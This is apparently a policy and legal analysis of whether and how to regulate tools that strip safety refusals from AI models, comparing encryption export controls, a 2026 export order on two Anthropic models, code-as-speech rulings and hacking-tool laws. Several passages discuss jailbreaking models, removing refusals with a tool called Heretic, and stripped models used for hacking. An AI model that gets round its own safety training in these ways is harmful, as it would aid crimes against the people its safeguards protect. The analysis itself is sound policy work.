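A computer that tries a billion keys a second would take about 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key and about 10²² years to try every 128-bit key. Exported software with 40-bit keys therefore protected data from casual snooping but not from an intelligence agency.

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away PGP, a program that let ordinary people use strong encryption for their email. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years for exporting a munition without a licence, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then people around the world were using PGP. Supporters later printed its source code in books, which could legally be exported, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

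The government relaxed the controls in two main steps. In November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Companies could then export encryption of any strength after a single review if the product allowed key recovery, meaning that someone other than the user could retrieve the key. For two years they could also export products without key recovery, with keys of up to 56 bits, if they promised to develop products that allowed it. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the remaining restrictions. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a review, and programmers could post encryption source code online if they notified the government.

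### What the controls achieved

Officials acknowledged that more countries were learning to make sophisticated encryption, but argued that the most capable were allies that also saw a need for controls. They cited agreements in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls. The group later extended its controls to intrusion software.

Some of the best evidence that the controls had an effect comes from the companies that opposed them. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that most firms did not want to pay for two versions of a product, one for Americans and one for export. The administration had no power to limit encryption at home, so it relied on this reluctance to influence what Americans could buy. The companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, and so conceded that the controls were holding back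 their products. Since most people use whatever security comes with their software, the controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption for several years.

The main argument against the controls was foreign availability, meaning that buyers abroad could get comparable products from non-US suppliers. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a market survey done for the Cyberspace Policy Institute at George Washington University, found 805 hardware and software products from 35 countries outside the United States, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016). The 2016 paper repeated the survey and found 865 products, 546 of them foreign. The lower foreign total doesn't show that foreign production shrank, because two surveys 17 years apart probably searched differently. The 2016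 survey found very few of the 1999 products still on the market.

The 1999 survey established that a determined buyer had many encryption products to choose from. A count of products doesn't show how many people used them or how well they worked, so it is compatible with the companies' complaint. The controls could have kept strong encryption from everyone who didn't go looking for it, even if determined buyers could still get it. The studies of piracy websites suggest the same division between determined and casual users.

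The controls also left lasting weaknesses in web security that were overlooked at the time. To serve customers abroad, programmers had built weakened "export" modes into the software that protects web traffic, and many servers still accepted these modes 15 years after the rules had stopped requiring them. In March 2015, researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack in which someone who could intercept a connection tricked the browser and the website into using an export-strength key, then broke that key with about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of websites with certificates that browsers trusted were vulnerable. Logjam, disclosed two months later, exploited a weakened version of a different method of agreeing on keys, and about 8 percent of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable to it. These figures don't measure how many sites were actually attacked.

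A ban on removal tools would not create the same kind of flaw, because nobody would have to weaken a product to comply with it. But the damage from a ban could still outlast its benefit, as happened with the encryption controls. Their benefit was a delay that ended by 2000, while some of the damage lasted until at least 2015, and nobody who weighed the policy in the 1990s could have estimated that damage.

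### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to AI models. Its letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign person could use the company's Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to press reports it cites, another American company had warned officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and reach their full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

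On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. It withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days of controls, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Their legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. Someone who queries a hosted model receives an answer and never sees the weights or source code. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on many of its answers. But under the same regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not an export, even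 though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that the department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treating remote access to software as outside its control, and that a bill to let it control such access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

Within about a week of the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that two security firms found it matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. Members of Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could jailbreak it. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing their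 systems. Uren describes an apparently modestly skilled hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two older American models. He thinks a model running on the hacker's own computer could now do the same work.

GLM-5.2 was a substitute for some American models, but not clearly for the two the order covered. Axios compares it with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Anthropic's tests it trailed even the earlier Mythos Preview, though GLM-5.3 nearly closed that gap by the end of August. A lasting order might therefore have kept the most advanced hacking abilities scarce for a few months, which would help mainly if defenders used that time to fix flaws.

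One of the two firms, Graphistry, also suggested that Z.ai had built GLM-5.2 by distilling American models. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If Graphistry was right, GLM-5.2 existed partly because Z.ai had access to the American models, and tighter control over access might have delayed it. Distillation makes foreign availability a weaker objection to controls on closed models than it was to controls on encryption, because European programmers did not need to query an American product millions of times to write their own encryption software.

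The objection is stronger for removal tools than it was for encryption, because Weidmann wrote Heretic in Germany and the method behind it is in a published paper. American regulators have gained one advantage since the 1990s, because much of the world now downloads its code and models from two American companies, GitHub and Hugging Face.

### Whether export rules cover published weights

None of the American export measures of 2025 and early 2026 restricted weights that a developer had already published. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the export of advanced closed models' weights but exempted published weights, as *The Open Weight Paradox* explains. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The order of June 2026 named two closed models.

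The regulations also have a general exclusion for software that its owner has made widely available. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this is a plausible defence even for Anthropic, whose weights are secret. It is a much better fit for a model that anyone can download, and an equally good fit for a free removal tool with public source code. The Commerce Department would have to change the exclusion before it could use export law against either.

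By July, Washington and Beijing were both considering further steps. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected Washington to add some Chinese technology companies to its Entity List and reported that Beijing was weighing export restrictions on its own open-weight models. The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to a company, so a listing would not by itself stop them from downloading its models. A Chinese export restriction, however, could block future releases.

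### Bernstein, Junger and Corley

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts first decide whether the amendment covers an activity and, if it does, how strong a reason the government needs to regulate it. A law that targets speech because of its content must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Few laws pass this test, which is called strict scrutiny. A law that targets something else but incidentally burdens speech faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires that it serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

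Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s. The State Department refused him permission to publish its source code, the version of a program that people write and read, or a paper describing the method. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled for Bernstein in 1999. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. It did not decide whether object code, the translation that a computer runs, is also protected. Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and that the dispute ended before that panel ruled. The opinion is therefore not binding, though lawyers still cite it for the slogan "code is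 speech".

Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same controls because he wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people also can't read. It held that a court should consider what the code does only when applying intermediate scrutiny to the restriction. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back without deciding whether the controls would pass that test.

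The controls never faced that test, but the copyright ban did. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that the DVD-decrypting program DeCSS was partly speech, because a programmer could learn from reading it. But it was also a tool that, unlike a recipe, people could use without understanding it. The judges concluded that Congress had targeted only the program's ability to unlock discs, not the ideas it expressed. They therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban on posting the code.

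### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a company in Texas, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including a plastic pistol with no serial number. New Jersey acted against the company in 2018, after it had settled a legal fight with the federal government, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (Richmond Journal of Law & Technology, 2026). The state made it a crime to distribute code that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun, unless the recipient is a registered or licensed manufacturer.

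In February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against the company in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Krause (2026) accepted that the First Amendment can cover code but held that "purely functional code" with no expressive use falls outside it. She rejected the comparison with music because a score has no purely functional use. She noted that almost any act can teach something, but robbing a bank to show someone how it is done does not make the robbery speech. In her view, courts should instead consider the code's technical nature and purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what it communicates, if anything.

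The judges upheld the dismissal of the case because they could not tell from the complaint what the company's gun files did or expressed. The company had declined a chance to add those details. The ruling therefore did not establish that gun files are unprotected speech.

Under the Sixth Circuit's approach in Junger's case, once a programmer shows that the code communicates something, the government must justify its law. The Third Circuit requires the programmer to show first that the law burdens an expressive use of the code, and a programmer who fails loses before the government has to justify anything. Defense Distributed's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that this order is wrong, because incitement and threats also have practical effects, yet courts treat them as speech and then ask whether the government may punish them. They add that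 a federal court in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's test within two weeks. The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) lists New Jersey's brief opposing review on 25 November 2026, and no decision yet on whether the justices will hear the case.

### A paper, a removal tool and a set of weights

A research paper on how refusal works is speech under all of these approaches. A ban on papers that explain how to remove refusals would target their content, so it would face strict scrutiny and almost certainly fail. The protection has limits. The Second Circuit cited an earlier case in which the First Amendment did not protect people who taught others to build an explosive device. But the law in that case applied only if they knew or intended that their students would use the lessons in a civil disorder, which is very different from publishing a paper for other researchers.

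The source code of a removal tool like Heretic is a closer case. The Sixth Circuit would treat it as protected speech and apply intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on it. The Second Circuit would probably treat it like DeCSS. Under the Third Circuit's questions, the answer is mixed, because programmers can read Heretic's code and learn a method from it, but most users presumably just run it. The law might therefore treat the same file differently depending on whether a researcher posts it for study or someone packages it for people who will never read the code.

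The government objected to DeCSS because it unlocked films for copying, but it would object to Heretic because of some of the text that models write after Heretic changes them. A defender of Heretic could therefore argue that the law targets the content of that text and should face strict scrutiny. The government could answer that it is regulating the tool, not the text, and that much of the danger comes from working malware, which the Third Circuit says legislators may restrict. That answer is fairly convincing for malware, but not for a law that also restricts removing a Chinese model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square.

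Model weights are the most disputed kind of code. Rozenshtein argues that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute them, because their main use is to instruct a machine. An experienced engineer can read a short program but learns nothing by looking at a model's billions of numbers. He accepts two exceptions. The first is publishing weights as a protest, in which case a restriction would have to pass intermediate scrutiny. The second is a ban that stops people from using a model at all, which he compares to banning a video game whose code nobody reads. He considers the second exception minor because most people use models over the internet and don't need the weights.

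That last step is weaker for stripped models than for models in general. If every large company's hosted model refuses a question, a person may need the weights to get a lawful answer. Researchers also publish weights so that others can examine them, and work on the refusal direction depended on such access. Rozenshtein answers this second point with an analogy from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, that a padlock isn't speech even though handing one over is the best way to explain it.

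*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) takes the opposite view, starting from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). In that case, a Supreme Court majority indicated that social media companies exercise protected editorial judgement when they choose what to show. If training a model to answer some questions and refuse others is a similar judgement, then so is retraining or editing it to answer differently. The comparison fits someone who deliberately removes political refusals better than someone who strips out every refusal without considering what the model will then write.

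Rozenshtein's argument seems to fit the existing cases better, since courts in those cases protected code because people read it. But none of those courts ruled on weights, and a court that thinks first about the people reading a model's answers could easily reach Paradis's conclusion.

### Rules a court would be likely to uphold

Laws against harmful use would be the easiest to defend. Someone who uses a model stripped of its safety training to defraud a pensioner has committed fraud, which the government can punish without violating the First Amendment.

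Rules for companies that sell access, such as duties to keep logs or check customers' identities, would also stand a good chance of being upheld because they regulate how a business operates. The Second Circuit let the government require sellers of currency-trading software to register because the sellers told customers to follow its signals mechanically. That ruling supports such rules only weakly, since a chatbot's customers usually read its answers and decide for themselves what to do. Customers could also object that identity checks discourage them from asking about lawful but embarrassing subjects.

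A ban on supplying removal tools could survive a court challenge if legislators drafted it narrowly. It would have to target what a tool does to a model, exclude papers and general analysis libraries, and cover only the removal of refusals that guard against serious crimes. New Jersey's law on printable gun files is a partial guide to the wording. The Third Circuit found it clear enough because a court can determine as a matter of fact whether a file can program a printer to make a gun. A law covering any software "able to remove refusals" would be just as clear, but it would also cover ordinary retraining software and so burden far more speech than necessary.

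Evidence would matter as much as drafting. Even under intermediate scrutiny, the Supreme Court has required the government to show that the harm is real and that the law will reduce it directly and materially. The film studios could point to a program that copied their discs. A government defending a ban on removal tools would have to show that stripped models add to crime and that a ban would make them scarcer. It would find little evidence in the records of misuse so far, beyond abusive role-play and some hacking services.

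A ban on publishing stripped weights would avoid some of the problems of a ban on source code if Rozenshtein is right, but would face strict scrutiny if Paradis is. Requiring a license before publication would be the hardest rule to defend, at least for papers and source code. Bernstein objected to this kind of rule. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher 2025) examines proposals to license AI models and classify AI research, and finds that the Constitution significantly constrains what the government can do.

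## Laws on hacking tools and the publication of exploits

Hacking software is probably the closest precedent for removal tools, because much of it is free and hired security testers need the same programs as intruders. Governments have tried criminal law, export controls and reporting duties, while companies and police have pursued illegal copies and paid services. Researchers have counted attacks before and after some of these measures, so the evidence on displacement is better than it is for encryption.

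### Exploits, proofs of concept and frameworks

An exploit is a technique or program that uses a flaw in software to make a computer do something its owner has not authorised. *Evaluating the Performance of Twitter-based Exploit Detectors* (2020) distinguishes proofs of concept, which researchers write to demonstrate a flaw, from real-world exploits, which people write for attacks. A proof of concept may only crash a program or open the calculator. Some proofs of concept would work in a real attack, and others are too impractical.

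An exploit framework packages many exploits with the other things an intruder needs, so the user can choose from a list instead of writing code. The best known is Metasploit, a free program that the American researcher H. D. Moore released in 2003. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product from 2012, is mainly for use after a break-in. It puts a small program called a beacon on the victim's machine, which lets the operator explore the network remotely. Security teams buy it to imitate real attackers, and criminals use pirated copies.

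Defenders want exploits published so they can test whether a flaw affects their own systems and whether a repair worked. Vendors also tend to release patches sooner when a flaw is public. In a 2010 study, the economists Ashish Arora and Rahul Telang and two colleagues found that a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times after disclosure.

The case against publication, as *Advanced Pasta Threat* (Litvak, 2020) summarises it, is that free tools arm attackers and spare them the expense of developing their own. The arguments for and against publication can both be true of the same exploit, so much depends on whether attackers or defenders use it faster.

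### What publication does to attacks

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used records from honeypots, decoy computers set up to attract intruders. On average, flaws that were public and already had a patch drew more attacks than flaws that were secret or still unpatched. After accounting for the passage of time, they found that patching an already public flaw reduced attacks, while patching a previously unknown flaw set off a burst of attacks that then died down.

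The burst occurs because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program, see what the vendor changed and work out where the flaw was. They could still do this under a ban on publishing exploits.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared fully disclosed security flaws with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks to more targets, but did not change the total volume of attacks. They also found a stronger effect when many flaws became public at once, perhaps because defenders were too busy to deal with them all.

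Publication can do harm even when the total number of attacks is unchanged, because an attack in the first week is more likely to hit an unpatched machine than the same attack six months later. Still, this is evidence that publication makes attacks happen earlier, which is a weaker claim than saying it causes additional attacks.

Studies that link exploit code to attacks on particular flaws also give the critics limited support. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) cites earlier work by Allodi and Massacci, who concluded that a proof of concept in ExploitDB, a large public archive, is a poor sign that anyone is attacking the flaw. Activity in criminal markets seems to be a better sign. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) followed exploits on sale in one such market and found later attacks on 93 percent of the critical flaws and 62 percent of the others. Exploits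 that the market's members discussed more were also more likely to appear in attacks.

Even a strong correlation between published exploits and attacks would be hard to interpret, because the same flaws attract both researchers and criminals. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) found public proofs of concept for 43.8 percent of code-injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands into a program, but for only 10.3 percent of a common type of memory error. Code-injection flaws tend to be easy to exploit and to cause serious damage, so criminals would presumably prefer them even if nobody published exploits.

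Record-keeping errors can also create a false link between published exploits and attacks. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) found that 40 percent of the attacks in its first dataset were ExploitDB entries that software had misfiled as sightings of attacks. Correcting the mistake cut the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86. In the corrected data, the first evidence of an attack came a median of 298 days after disclosure, and the first recorded proof of concept a median of 610 days after. This order does not establish that attackers seldom wait for public code, because the two medians need not cover the same flaws and the dataset misses exploits first posted elsewhere.

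The newest evidence comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian technology firms that could not get the model. The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a starting rate of 1.4 percent, and the number of exploited flaws did not change. If disclosure mainly helped attackers, attacks on these firms' products should have risen.

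Mosk attributes most of the fall to a drop in zero-days, flaws that attackers are already using when they become public. Defenders with the model apparently found some flaws before attackers did. The result supports disclosing flaws more clearly than it supports publishing exploits, because a vendor's notice usually comes with a repair and without attack code. It also covers only vendors' repairs, not whether customers installed them. But across all software, Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) counted 215 actively exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, up from 161 a year earlier.

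### Which free tools attackers adopt

An exploit loses much of its value once people install the patch, whereas a general attack tool can stay useful for years. Litvak, a researcher at the security firm Intezer, mapped how attackers had used such tools. According to Information Security Buzz (2020), the survey covered 129 open-source tools and drew on malware samples and published reports. Litvak built a program to generate the patterns that each of dozens of code libraries leaves in software built with it, then searched Intezer's malware collection for them.

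Attackers from small criminal gangs to state agencies had adopted free tools. Their favourites included libraries that hide code in a computer's memory and programs for controlling a machine remotely. They rarely used tools that took understanding to operate, even powerful ones, and Litvak suggested that authors could discourage criminals by making tools more complicated. Heretic's author did the opposite by writing a program whose main attraction is that it takes almost no understanding to use.

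The survey shows that attackers adopted free libraries, but nobody measured how many additional attacks this made possible. A state agency that borrowed a library could have written its own, at some expense. Borrowed code also helps defenders find attackers. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* reports that Intezer found almost undetected tools belonging to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, by looking for programs that contained one of these public libraries.

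### Criminal laws on tools

The main international law on hacking tools is Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. The United States and other non-European countries have also joined. Under Article 6, members agree to make it a crime to produce, sell, import or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for computer offences such as illegal access. A prosecutor must also prove that the supplier acted without right and intended someone to use the program for such an offence.

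The drafters considered covering only programs made exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could almost never prove this. Covering every program that criminals might use would have included administrators' ordinary tools. They settled on programs made "primarily" for crime and added a paragraph protecting authorised testing. Members may also opt out of most of the article, provided they still ban the sale and distribution of stolen passwords and similar access codes.

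Britain's law is broader. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, in force since 2008, covers anyone who makes or supplies an "article", including a program, intending it for use in a computer offence. It also covers anyone who supplies an article "believing that it is likely to be used" in one, even if the supplier has no criminal purpose and the article wasn't designed for crime. The author of a popular free tool may well believe that someone will misuse it, and the statute doesn't specify how likely the misuse must be.

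Guidance for prosecutors narrows the offence in practice. Under it, prosecutors should consider whether the supplier developed the article solely for crime, whether shops sell it openly and whether many people use it lawfully. Metasploit easily passes those tests. But the guidance is only advice, and prosecutors can revise it without a vote in Parliament, so it may not reassure a cautious researcher.

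Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a similar argument. Since 2007, section 202c of the country's criminal code has punished people who prepare to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing programs "whose purpose" is to commit those offences. The managing director of a security company, a university teacher and a computer user complained to the court that the section could make their ordinary activities criminal.

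The court declined to take up the complaints in May 2009 because it concluded that the section did not put the complainants at risk of prosecution. A program suitable for crime falls under the section only if someone developed or altered it intending to commit such offences. That intention must be visible from outside, for instance in the program's design or in advertising aimed at illegal uses. The court added that a tester who obtains real malware to examine a client's system, with the client's consent, does not intend an offence.

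Under that ruling, a general removal tool would probably be legal even if German law treated the removal of refusals like data espionage, because a prosecutor would need evidence that its developer had made it for criminals. A developer who advertised a model with its refusals removed for stealing passwords would have a much weaker defense.

### Prosecutions and withdrawn research

Several people have been convicted after selling tools to criminals. In Britain, Goncalo Esteves ran a website where customers could check whether antivirus programs would detect their malware, and sold software to disguise it. He pleaded guilty to computer misuse and money laundering offences and received a two-year sentence in 2018. In the United States, Taylor Huddleston sold NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely. He described it as a cheap tool for administrators and disabled the copies of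 some customers who misused it, but he advertised it on a hacking forum. He admitted knowingly helping people break into computers, and in 2018 a court sentenced him to 33 months in prison.

A French case involved conduct much closer to ordinary security research. The head of a security firm in Montpellier posted working exploit information on the firm's public website. French law allowed such publication only for a "legitimate reason", and in October 2009 France's highest criminal court upheld his conviction. The judges reasoned that, as an expert, he knew attackers could use what he posted. The fine was only 1,000 euros, but the same reasoning could apply to almost any competent researcher who publishes an exploit. Germany's constitutional court had taken nearly the opposite view five months earlier, although both countries were implementing the same treaty article.

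Researchers also withdrew work without being prosecuted. When section 202c took effect in 2007, Stefan Esser, a German PHP expert, removed exploits from a website about the language's flaws. The hacker group Phenoelit closed its German site, and the developer of KisMAC, a program for testing wireless networks, stopped work on it in Germany. A technology magazine filed a criminal complaint against the government's information security agency for pointing readers to a password-cracking program, but prosecutors declined to pursue the agency.

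These withdrawals are better evidence of a chilling effect than petition signatures, because people removed code and gave the law as their reason. They did so almost immediately, two years before the constitutional court explained that the law did not apply to most such work. Some of the code probably stayed available on foreign sites. If so, the law burdened German researchers while doing little to keep the material from criminals.

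### The export control on "intrusion software"

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had already coordinated controls on encryption, added surveillance tools to its control lists. Reporters and human rights groups had found two European products, FinFisher and Hacking Team's spyware, in use against dissidents. The new entry defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's defences, and then take data, alter data, or make a program run instructions supplied from outside.

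The controls covered the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the "technology" for developing it. The negotiators tried not to restrict the software itself. The control on technology caused most of the trouble, because many ordinary exploits meet the definition of intrusion software, so a private explanation of how to write one could count as controlled technology. This was true even when a researcher was sending the explanation to the vendor who had to fix the flaw.

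The US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015. Companies would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, and the department would have refused licences by default for products that supported zero-day exploits. It received well over 200 comments, most of them hostile. Google warned that it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences because its security staff work in many countries and discuss flaws with one another every day. Others pointed out that getting a licence could take weeks, even during an attack. The department withdrew the draft and went back to its partners to renegotiate.

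Other members had already put the control into effect. In 2015 HP withdrew its sponsorship of a Tokyo contest that awards researchers prizes for breaking into phones, because of Japan's rules, and a smaller contest went ahead. The same year, Grant Willcox, a student at the University of Northumbria in England, left the exploits out of his published dissertation, citing Wassenaar and his university's ethics rules. The controls did not apply to published material, so he may have been free to print the exploits, but he withheld them for fear of breaking the rules.

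In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the software entry to products for the "command and control" of intrusion software, and excluded ordinary updating systems. The American rule, issued in October 2021 and effective from March 2022, lets companies send most of these products to most countries without applying for a licence. Companies generally still need a licence to send them to governments that raise security or human rights concerns, and they need one when they have reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without permission. The regulations' exclusion for widely available software also applies to these products.

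Fixing the control took four years internationally and eight in the United States. This suggests that officials can draft a workable control on hacking products once they separate the sale of a finished system from conversations among researchers. It also suggests that they can easily miss that distinction at first, since the negotiators meant to protect research but still wrote a text that applied to it.

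### Whether the spyware trade shrank

The control did give governments some power over particular companies. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, after leaked emails exposed its customers. German prosecutors investigated FinFisher over unlicensed sales to Turkey. The company closed in 2022, and prosecutors charged four former managers the next year.

The trade as a whole does not seem to have shrunk. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, counted at least 74 governments that had obtained commercial spyware or digital forensics technology between 2011 and 2023. That count is cumulative, so it does not show whether the trade grew. But Israel's NSO Group became the industry's best-known supplier after 2013, and the Israeli government, which follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member, approved its exports.

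An export licensing requirement stops only the sales that the exporter's government wants to stop, and many governments wanted this industry to succeed or were its customers. We can therefore learn little from this evidence about what a determined group of states could achieve, but it suggests that listing a product under export law will not reduce its supply much when officials are willing to approve the sales.

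### China's rules on reporting flaws

China has tried to control information about security flaws before it becomes public. Under rules in force since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers normally may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix. They also may not release programs made specifically for dangerous exploitation, or share undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

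In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of free software, and told the American foundation that maintains the software. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended its information-sharing partnership with the company for six months because Alibaba had not promptly told the government. This early case drew attention to the order in which people reported flaws.

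Under the rules, the dangerous knowledge still exists, and a government sees it first. The Chinese state could use the early reports to repair its own networks or to attack other networks. Microsoft argued in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of zero-days, but it inferred this from timing, and those hackers may simply have become more skilled.

The rules also apply only to people under Chinese jurisdiction. Mosk notes that researchers elsewhere can publish flaws in Chinese products without the vendor's cooperation. That study tested whether Chinese disclosure had tightened around the launch of Glasswing in April 2026 and found no sign of it. It did not measure the effect of the rules in 2021.

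### Illegal copies of Cobalt Strike

Private companies have claimed more success than governments. Criminals used a pirated copy of Cobalt Strike in the 2021 attack that hijacked more than 80 percent of the IT system of Ireland's health service. Over two years, criminals used such copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices, according to Microsoft. In March 2023 Microsoft, a health-sector security group and Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, won an order from a federal court in New York that let them ask internet companies to disconnect servers running pirated copies. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* describes this as a change from disrupting individual malware networks to trying to remove illegal copies of a legitimate tool.

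In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in use had fallen by 80 percent in two years. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* adds that a 2024 operation led by British police flagged 690 internet addresses in 27 countries, and that providers had taken down 593 of them. Fortra credits automated takedown notices with shortening the time a server stays online, to less than a week in the United States.

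Fortra measured the 80 percent fall itself, but data from Spamhaus, an independent organisation that tracks malicious internet activity, allow a partial check. Spamhaus counts the servers criminals use to control infected machines. The table gives its half-yearly figures for Cobalt Strike and for Sliver, a free, open-source tool that does much the same job.

| Period | Cobalt Strike servers | Sliver servers | Both |
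|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 | 6,428 |
| January–June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 | 4,013 |
| July–December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 | 4,232 |
| January–June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 | 5,284 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 | 5,355 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 | 4,118 |

The action had no visible effect at first. The number of Cobalt Strike servers barely changed in the third quarter of 2023, according to Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Q3–2023* (2023). Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* for January to June 2024 then recorded a fall of 41 percent, but the next edition, for July to December 2024, found a rise of 12 percent in the months just before Fortra's announcement. That left the count only about a third below its level in late 2023. Fortra's figure may still be accurate, because it counts copies, and one pirated copy can run on many servers. But it doesn't show that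 attacks through Cobalt Strike had fallen by anything like 80 percent.

The large fall came later. Spamhaus recorded a modest decline in the second half of 2025, and the 2026 edition reported a 68 percent drop in the following six months, when Sliver overtook Cobalt Strike. Spamhaus leaves open whether the crackdown worked, attackers changed their preferences, or both.

Over the whole two and a half years, Cobalt Strike lost about 4,500 servers and Sliver, a free substitute, gained about 2,200, offsetting roughly half the fall. The crackdown appears less effective in the final six months, when servers for the two tools together fell by 23 percent while all the other control servers in the count fell by about a third. Attackers who gave up Cobalt Strike in early 2026 may therefore have largely moved to Sliver. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* also reports that competing tools gained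 ground during 2025, when Cobalt Strike still accounted for about half of the firm's detections of offensive tools. It warns that the firm's coverage keeps expanding, which makes comparisons between years unreliable.

The crackdown depended on Fortra's ownership of Cobalt Strike. Fortra sells the software, so it could tell paying customers from pirates and use copyright law against the pirates. Nobody can pirate Sliver, because its licence lets anyone copy it. The same is true of a free tool for removing safety training, and its author would have neither the legal means nor much reason to stop people from copying it.

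### Police action against DDoS-for-hire sites

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Anyone can rent such attacks from "booters", websites that charge from a few dollars a month and often claim to offer stress testing. Their customers tend to have little technical skill. Police can act against booters more easily than against a downloadable program, because each booter needs a working website, a payment system and customers who can find it.

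In December 2018 the FBI seized the domains of 15 booters. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that within three days one of them had a new domain among the world's million most visited sites. Its operator had registered that domain six months before the seizure. Attacks fell for a few weeks and then recovered.

The police tried again on a larger scale. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measures the effects with unusually good data, because the police redirected visitors from the seized sites to a page that the researchers ran. The researchers also used attack records from honeypots and a network security company, and the booters' own published totals. The first wave, in December 2022, took down 48 booters, about half of those operating. Twenty-five returned, in a median of 19 hours. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent, but for about six weeks at most. A second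 wave, in May 2023, took down 11 booters and had no clear effect on attacks. All 11 returned, in a median of 42 hours.

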